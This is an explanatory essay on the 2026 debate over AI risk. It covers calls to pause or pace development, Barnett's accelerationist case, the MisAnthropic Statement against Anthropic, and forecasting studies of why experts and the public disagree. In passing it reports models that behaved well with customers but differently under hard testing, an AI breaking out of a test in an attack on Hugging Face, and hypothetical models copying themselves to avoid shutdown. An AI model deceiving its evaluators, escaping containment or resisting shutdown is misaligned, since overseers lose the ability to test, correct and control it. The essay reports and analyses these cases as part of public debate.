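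MIRI's leaders already thought that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and they had not become more frightened. They had become less hopeful about a technical solution and slightly more hopeful about a political one. The Future of Life Institute also went from calling for a pause to calling for a ban in its 2025 statement.

### Pause now, or prepare to slow down later

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less than either organisation. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least until the driver can switch the engine off.

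Some signatories backed pacing rather than a pause despite being very afraid of AI. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent. He saw another 30 per cent chance of a future that had some good things but fell far short of what a wiser civilisation could have had. He called these numbers very approximate. He was still "very happy" to have signed the letter, which did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

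The two groups disagree mainly about whether a company should stop before its rivals do. Geoffrey Irving, who thinks it should, has stressed that his conclusion is not obvious and depends on how dangerous the situation is. As a hypothetical example, suppose five companies each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe this year. The total risk is about 9.6 per cent, and a company that stops alone lowers it to 7.8 per cent, a small reduction in return for giving up its business. If each company runs a 20 per cent risk, one company's withdrawal lowers the total from about 67 per cent to 59 per cent, a much larger reduction.

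A 59 per cent risk is still high, so Irving's case relies heavily on his other claim, that when one company or researcher stops, others find it easier to do the same. If one rival also stops, the risk falls to 49 per cent. If rivals hire the first company's researchers, win its customers and speed up, the risk could rise. The risk would barely change if most of the danger came from whichever company automated AI research first, because another company would do so instead.

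Those who think coordination must come first may accept the danger but doubt that one company can change much by stopping. Irving agrees that an industry-wide agreement would be far better than one company stopping, federal law better still, and treaties best of all. But he says these could take years, and he is not sure there is that much time. The two sides therefore disagree more about what should happen first than about the goal. Mowshowitz was not ready to support a full pause in August, but said his position could quickly change.

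The value of either policy also depends on how people use the time. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote that, as far as Shavit knew, only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on how to keep self-improving AI aligned and under control. Shavit thought any good researcher at a leading lab could do much of this work. Examples included building better monitors, and removing the opportunities to cheat from old training tasks to see whether a new model still learned to cheat. If that is right, a company could start moving staff to this work without waiting for a treaty, and a pause would achieve little if the company did not move them.

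The demand for a pause also gained a powerful supporter outside the safety movement, Senator Bernie Sanders. In August, he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development and threatening action in the Senate if they did not. He reminded them that Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its ability to build models got ahead of its safety procedures, and that OpenAI and Meta had published promises to stop development at a critical level of danger. He also told them that their own scientists had called for "a pause button", which exaggerated what the July letter said.

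The responses show that the old promises had little effect. OpenAI had just declared that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical threshold. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman made clear he still meant to release it soon. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise six months before Sanders quoted it.

### People who moved toward acceleration

Some people who knew the safety movement's arguments well moved the other way. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing power and AI capability. People who fear fast progress rely heavily on Epoch's figures. In 2025 the three left to found Mechanize, a company whose declared aim is to automate all work. Calling them former doomers would be misleading, because forecasting rapid progress is different from expecting it to end badly. But they had spent years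 among people who expected it to end badly, and they came to different conclusions.

Barnett has explained his reasons in an argument addressed to longtermists, who think that effects on the very distant future should count heavily in decisions made now. Their usual case against acceleration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If humanity survives, it could spread through space and eventually number far more than 10²³ people. Speeding up technology might save a few billion lives, but extinction would prevent all of those future lives. On this view, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than any gain from going faster.

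Barnett's reply runs as follows:

1. Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid, which would leave nobody to spread through space. An AI that destroyed humanity would still be there, and could go on to build a civilisation of its own.
2. What AI puts at risk is therefore the eight billion people alive today, which would be a terrible loss but not an astronomical one.
3. Those same people stand to gain from AI. Anything capable enough to kill everyone would also be capable enough to cure diseases, and perhaps ageing.
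4. So the decision depends on ordinary quantities: how many people a delay would condemn to die of things AI could have cured, and how much it would reduce the risk.

Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime who might have lived. Both judgments fit the arithmetic, though his billion looks high. Somewhat over 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would lose about 600 million lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the world's eight billion people. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point, close to the 0.7 that follows from Charles Jones's equations.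 A firm accelerationist and a cautious economist can therefore agree on how much risk reduction would justify a year's delay, and disagree only about how much a delay would achieve.

The second step is less secure because it assumes that a civilisation of machines would matter morally as much as a human one. Barnett sees no good reason to believe that only biological minds have moral value. But someone who sees even a 1 per cent chance that the machines would feel nothing must still count an expected loss of 1 per cent of 10²³ lives, far more than eight billion. Barnett therefore needs his other objection, that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that a delay may only postpone a transition to machine control that will happen anyway. This is the better argument, since economists still cannot agree what a housing law will do in twenty years.

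Barnett's conclusion also depends on two factual claims, that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He bases the second on the history of aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics, which became safe through wide use and not through long reflection beforehand. But no aircraft accident could have killed everyone who might have learned from it. He also saw no evidence that the good behaviour of current models was a pretence. The attacks of July 2026 did not prove that it was, but they showed that models which behave well with customers can behave very differently during a hard test.

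A reader suggested that society could speed up work on specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and slow down work on general ones. Barnett answered that general agents would do far more for medicine, and that their usefulness is also what makes them risky. Many doomers would agree with that. Barnett has a commercial interest in the conclusion he draws from it, since Mechanize sells what customers need to train such agents.

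Other people became less worried without becoming accelerationists. Steven Pinker and Robin Hanson persuaded Richard Hanania to worry less. After the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, a writer in the effective altruist world lowered their estimate of the chance of doom from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, while stressing that the figure was a matter of "vibes". The writer thought general AI now looked further off, so governments would have time to act. Revenue also seemed to be spreading across many companies, making any one of them less likely to become too powerful to govern. The writer added that the public was coming to dislike AI, and that models trained on human writing had turned out closer to human wishes than one might have expected.

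A commenter reasonably asked how that list added up to a fivefold reduction. Some of the reasons have also held up better than others since then. The public's dislike of AI has become a political force, but AI research sped up in 2026, which makes the belief that there would be plenty of time look much less plausible.

### What the MisAnthropic Statement says

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI even though it warns that people could lose control of such AI, or that a few could gain too much power from it. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude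 that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its reckless pursuit of power, which they say it justifies by appealing to "the greater good".

The Center had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Dario Amodei signed. Three and a half years later it was campaigning against his company, Anthropic. Max Tegmark similarly shifted from blaming the situation to blaming the people in it. In 2023 he described AI executives as trapped in a race none of them could leave. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" and accuses it of endangering everyone to enrich itself.

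The statement was published with about 90 signatures, and *AISN #86* reports more than 1,000 within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Soares, Irving and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which gives away open models. Pinker signed too, as did Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for pointing out language models' errors, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, told Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

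### Why one text could hold them

Few of the signatories published their reasons. The table lists Soares's own objection. For the other three, it lists the objection that best fits their earlier statements.

| Signatory | View of AI | Likely main objection to Anthropic | What he would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Superintelligence would probably kill everyone | It races toward self-improving AI without doing all it can to end the race | An international ban |
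| Guillaume Verdon | AI should advance quickly, with nobody steering it from the centre | It gathers power and helps to write the rules | Open competition and few rules |
| Steven Pinker | AI has real dangers, but stories of extinction are preposterous | It presents itself as safe while taking risks | Legal liability and payment for harm |
| Gary Marcus | Language models are unreliable and oversold | The public has only the company's word for its safety | Independent oversight by governments |

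The wording accommodates all four. The signatories say only that Anthropic has warned that self-improving AI could escape control, without asserting it themselves. Someone who believes the warning can conclude that the company is reckless, while someone who thinks it is nonsense can conclude that the company is dishonest. The warning also names two dangers, concentrated power and loss of control, and a signatory may care about only one of them. The closing phrase about the greater good probably pleased people who dislike effective altruism, as many accelerationists do.

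Verdon and Tegmark can both sign because "self-serving regulation" covers two contradictory complaints. Verdon can take it to mean that Anthropic wants rules that are too strict. That is the view of David Sacks, who was not among the first signatories but had earlier accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post quoted by 404 Media. Tegmark can take it to mean that Anthropic weakened the rules, which is the Future of Life Institute's complaint. The institute points out that the company would not support SB 1047 until Scott Wiener had removed important parts, and that a leaked draft bill of October 2026 would have undermined state laws.

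The statement does not commit anyone to a law, a pause or even pacing. The Future of Life Institute's announcement quotes a different final sentence, probably from an earlier draft, in which the signatories say "We must curb Anthropic's political influence". Curbing a company's influence would have required action, whereas readers can reject an attempt to amass power simply by disapproving of it.

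Like the Center's 2023 statement, the new one proposes no policy, but its signatories share an opponent instead of the concern about a danger that united the earlier group. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that accelerationists and doomers have moved closer together. If Congress took up Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training, Soares would probably think it too weak, and Verdon would probably oppose it.

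Some signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Verdon runs a company that designs computing hardware, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. These interests cannot explain why philosophers and mathematicians signed, but they are a reason to check whether the charges are true rather than rely on the number of signatories.

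### How well the charges hold up

The charge that Anthropic is racing toward what it warns about has good support. Before selling shares, an American company must file an account of its business and risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also found that the filing mentioned the risk of extinction only briefly. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, was much blunter in 2026, writing that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years.

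Tegmark's claim that Anthropic is the guiltiest of the companies is harder to establish. Much of the evidence for how fast Anthropic is automating research comes from its own filing and from METR, which it gave inside access. Other companies may be doing the same and disclosing less. OpenAI's models also carried out the worst of the known attacks. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September, criticised both companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

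Anthropic openly weakened its pledges. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company's September 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Investors then valued the company at around $4 billion. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with published goals on which it would grade itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense to promise to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. By November the company was worth $1.5 trillion, so a pause would have put far more money at stake.

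Kaplan argues that coordination must come first, and this is Anthropic's best answer to the statement. According to *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, the company reasoned that keeping its promises would leave it behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. The result, according to the same account, is a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Anthropic later began waiting 14 days before using a new model in research and postponed a training run, so it has accepted some delay on its own, though much less than Irving wants.

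Anthropic had already defended its record after Coxon resigned. A spokesperson said in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, from which it had removed the promise to pause. Anthropic could have stronger safeguards than its competitors and still be unsafe.

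Soares takes Anthropic's defence more seriously than the statement does. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), published the day after the statement, he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He therefore thinks Amodei should speak plainly about the danger. He complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic, a claim Coxon rejected almost at once.

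Amodei had called for a slowdown two months before Soares wrote, and eleven days afterwards he asked Congress for the power to stop his own company. Those are attempts to change the circumstances, but they don't show that he is doing everything in his power. If he were trying to, he would presumably have answered Cooper's question.

People in the safety movement disagree about Anthropic more than the signatures suggest. Its harshest critics think it did harm from the moment it was founded as a supposedly safer competitor to OpenAI, because the added competition took away more time to solve the problem than any later safety work could make up for. Mowshowitz (2026) is more generous in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written three weeks before the statement. He praised the company for taking bold stands despite substantial sacrifices and for building a relatively strong, though still inadequate,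 safety culture. He judged its leaked bill stronger in some ways than the proposal it was based on, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. He wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic may well solve the problems if competent and careful people can, but if they are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim whichever company is ahead.

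## What studies found about why people disagree on AI risk and what changes their minds

Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon signed the same statement about Anthropic, but neither has persuaded the other about AI itself. Individual cases like theirs or Noah Smith's can't show how often people change their minds, because people who do are more likely to write an essay about it than people who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice asked worried people and sceptics to argue for weeks or months while it recorded their estimates, and neither side's estimates changed much.

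### The 2022 tournament

The Institute held its first contest from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, who had strong records, but only in forecasting events a year or two ahead. Participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, first alone and later in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 couldn't be checked in time to award prizes, so for those the Institute rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would forecast.

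Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these final medians:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One participant, commenting on the announcement, doubted that written comment threads suited such a complicated subject. The sample was also unusual. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. The experts' median forecasts therefore represent persistent, fairly alarmed volunteers better than the field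 as a whole.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to embarrass them with the right answer. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The pattern also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

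### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with a smaller group and more conversation. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published in March 2024, describes the project. The researchers chose 22 people for their opposing views on AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11 were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists.

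For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The two sides understood each other's case and could summarise it well.

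The researchers also asked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance that by 2030 testers will find a model that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. She will raise her estimate of the risk to 18 per cent if they find one and lower it to 8 per cent if they don't. Her average future estimate is still 10 per cent (0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8), as it should be, because if she expected the answer to raise or lower her estimate on average, she should have changed it already.

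Maria's question is close to one of the best cruxes the participants found, which was whether METR or a similar group would discover such abilities by 2030. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to a leading crux would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. The sceptics' best cruxes concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried side's mostly concerned progress in making AI safe. AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, which people often argue about, was a poor crux for both sides.

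Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. This may reflect group loyalty, but it could just as well be a sensible response to informed people who share the participant's assumptions reaching a new conclusion. Either way, it suggests that a growth advocate like Dean Ball could persuade other growth advocates more easily than Eliezer Yudkowsky could.

The sceptics and the worried participants agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both groups saw about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans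 as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

Some of this disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict anything. One reader pointed out that people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, so they will always need longer arguments than people who expect past patterns to continue.

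### Have forecasters moved since?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Yet participants who did better on the settled questions overall were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than those who did worse. This is further evidence that a good forecasting record does not prove good judgement about danger, though the test is rough because many of the 38 questions concerned energy or weapons.

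The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger project that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In one question, respondents rate how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers the same people gave in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent rose by more than one level and 11 per cent fell by more than one.

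The superforecasters now expect AI to be nearly as important as the experts do, and on some questions they expect faster progress than the experts. For example, their median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

Fear of catastrophe does not seem to have risen in the same way. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 2 per cent chance if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and a 10 per cent chance if it progressed rapidly. The AI experts asked in 2022 had said 12 per cent. This doesn't establish a fall, because the newer panel includes economists and many others with no link to AI safety, but there is no sign of a rise. The most worried people may not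 have moved much either. Before a February 2026 summit for leaders of the AI safety movement, 59 attendees gave a median chance of 25 per cent that humanity would die out or permanently lose power by 2100.

Forecasters agree much more about smaller disasters than about extinction. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event, and the median superforecaster saw a 70 per cent chance. Somebody who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely can still expect the kind of accident that reporting rules and testing are meant to prevent.

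That survey closed on 10 June 2026, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The sceptics of 2023 had said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The attack is closer to that kind of evidence than anything they had seen in 2023, but it does not settle their best crux, because breaking out of a test does not show that an AI can survive independently and avoid shutdown. The next surveys should show whether the attack changed sceptics' views.

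### Do AI researchers know the arguments?

Sceptics might stay sceptical because they have never heard the case for worrying. Severin Field tested this in a survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that having more resources and no off switch would help a system reach almost any goal. This idea is safety researchers' main answer to Steven Pinker.

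Field found that the experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. The least concerned experts also knew the fewest of the safety movement's concepts. Their lack of concern may have come first, since people who think a danger is unreal have little reason to study it, so teaching them the concepts might not worry them. Ignorance may explain some casual dismissals, but not those of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who knew the arguments well and still barely changed their estimates.

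### Does the disagreement come down to speed?

In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) offers a simpler explanation: "Sincere disagreements about AI are usually disagreements about future AI capabilities." He sorts people into four groups by how capable they think AI is or will become. Many haven't absorbed what AI can already do. Others have, but expect little further progress. Some expect AI to do most digital work while daily life stays recognisable, and he puts Ball in this group. The rest, including Mowshowitz, expect superintelligence within our natural lifetimes.

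He thinks these expectations largely determine which policies seem reasonable. Someone who expects much better AI, but not superintelligence, has good reason to support testing, transparency, liability and preparations for pacing, because these have few downsides. Only someone who expects superintelligence has reason to accept measures with serious downsides, such as an international pause. A reader of *The Three AI Pills* added that believing in superintelligence shouldn't commit anyone to a particular date. This is a useful correction, because how far AI will go and how soon can call for different policies.

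People with different expectations also mean different things by "slow down". Suppose somebody proposes halving the speed of AI progress next year. Ann expects next year to bring as much progress as this year, so she would get half of this year's progress. Ben expects automated research to quadruple the speed, so he would still get twice this year's progress. Clara expects a fiftyfold increase, so she would get 25 times this year's progress. Only Ann would see AI move more slowly than it does now. Advocates of pacing might alienate fewer accelerationists if they specified a speed, though they would first need a way to measure it.

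The Institute's 2026 survey offers some evidence for Mowshowitz's claim. The median expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. But in the 2023 project, the two sides' final risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 150, even though both sides thought AI would very probably surpass people at most mental work this century. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the gap partly to disagreement about when AI will far exceed human abilities, and partly to disagreement about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

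A follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament provides a more direct test. Hadshar reports that participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

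People who share Mowshowitz's expectations also disagree about policy. Matthew Barnett and Soares both expect AI to surpass people at everything, but Barnett wants to build it quickly and Soares wants to ban it. Geoffrey Irving and Mowshowitz are both very alarmed, but in August only Irving thought a company should stop on its own. Samuel Hammond expects far faster progress than Ball does, but both want to prepare for pacing.

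Mowshowitz can accept some of these cases because he wrote "usually". In his August post on pacing, he also names other sources of disagreement, including how dangerous a given capability is and whether governments and companies can coordinate. But he thinks people mostly overlook one side of a trade-off because they expect so little progress, or so much, that that side seems not to matter. The word "sincere" is harder to defend, since anyone who accepts superintelligence but rejects his policies could be called insincere. His explanation best fits arguments between people who expect AI to stay modest and everyone else. It explains much less about arguments among people who expect superintelligence, who disagree about danger, values and politics.

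Expectations about how fast AI will advance do respond to events. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks when well-known forecasters expected artificial general intelligence to arrive. They generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. If policy views closely followed these expectations, they should have shifted back and forth too, but the views of Barnett and Soares, at least, have not.

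People may not need to agree about risk to agree on policy. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction differed about eightfold. But when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Which messages move the public

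In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, published a preregistered randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

The index ranks the messages against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were ready to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing takes seconds, and the trial can't show who would still care a year later. News events also affected the answers: anger about child safety surged in the week when sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok were in the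 news. British adults may respond differently from Americans, and officials may respond differently from both. ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures while talking about extinction.

The result is still awkward for the safety movement, because anger about the environment leads most naturally to the data-centre bans that the Institute for Progress fears. Talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from nearer problems, though. In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about extinction increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

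In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. The question included a benefit but only a vague drawback, so the result probably overstates how much delay people would accept if it meant waiting longer for a medicine.

The public's support for rules does not mean that it shares the doomers' fears. In the Institute's spring 2026 surveys, 42 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. But the public also thought a disaster was less likely than experts did. Its median estimate of the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for experts.

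Polls that ask for the chance of extinction deserve particular caution. In its 2022 project, the Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds (one in some number) than when asked for a percentage. An Institute employee commenting on its announcement said the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts, most of whom had already thought about the question.
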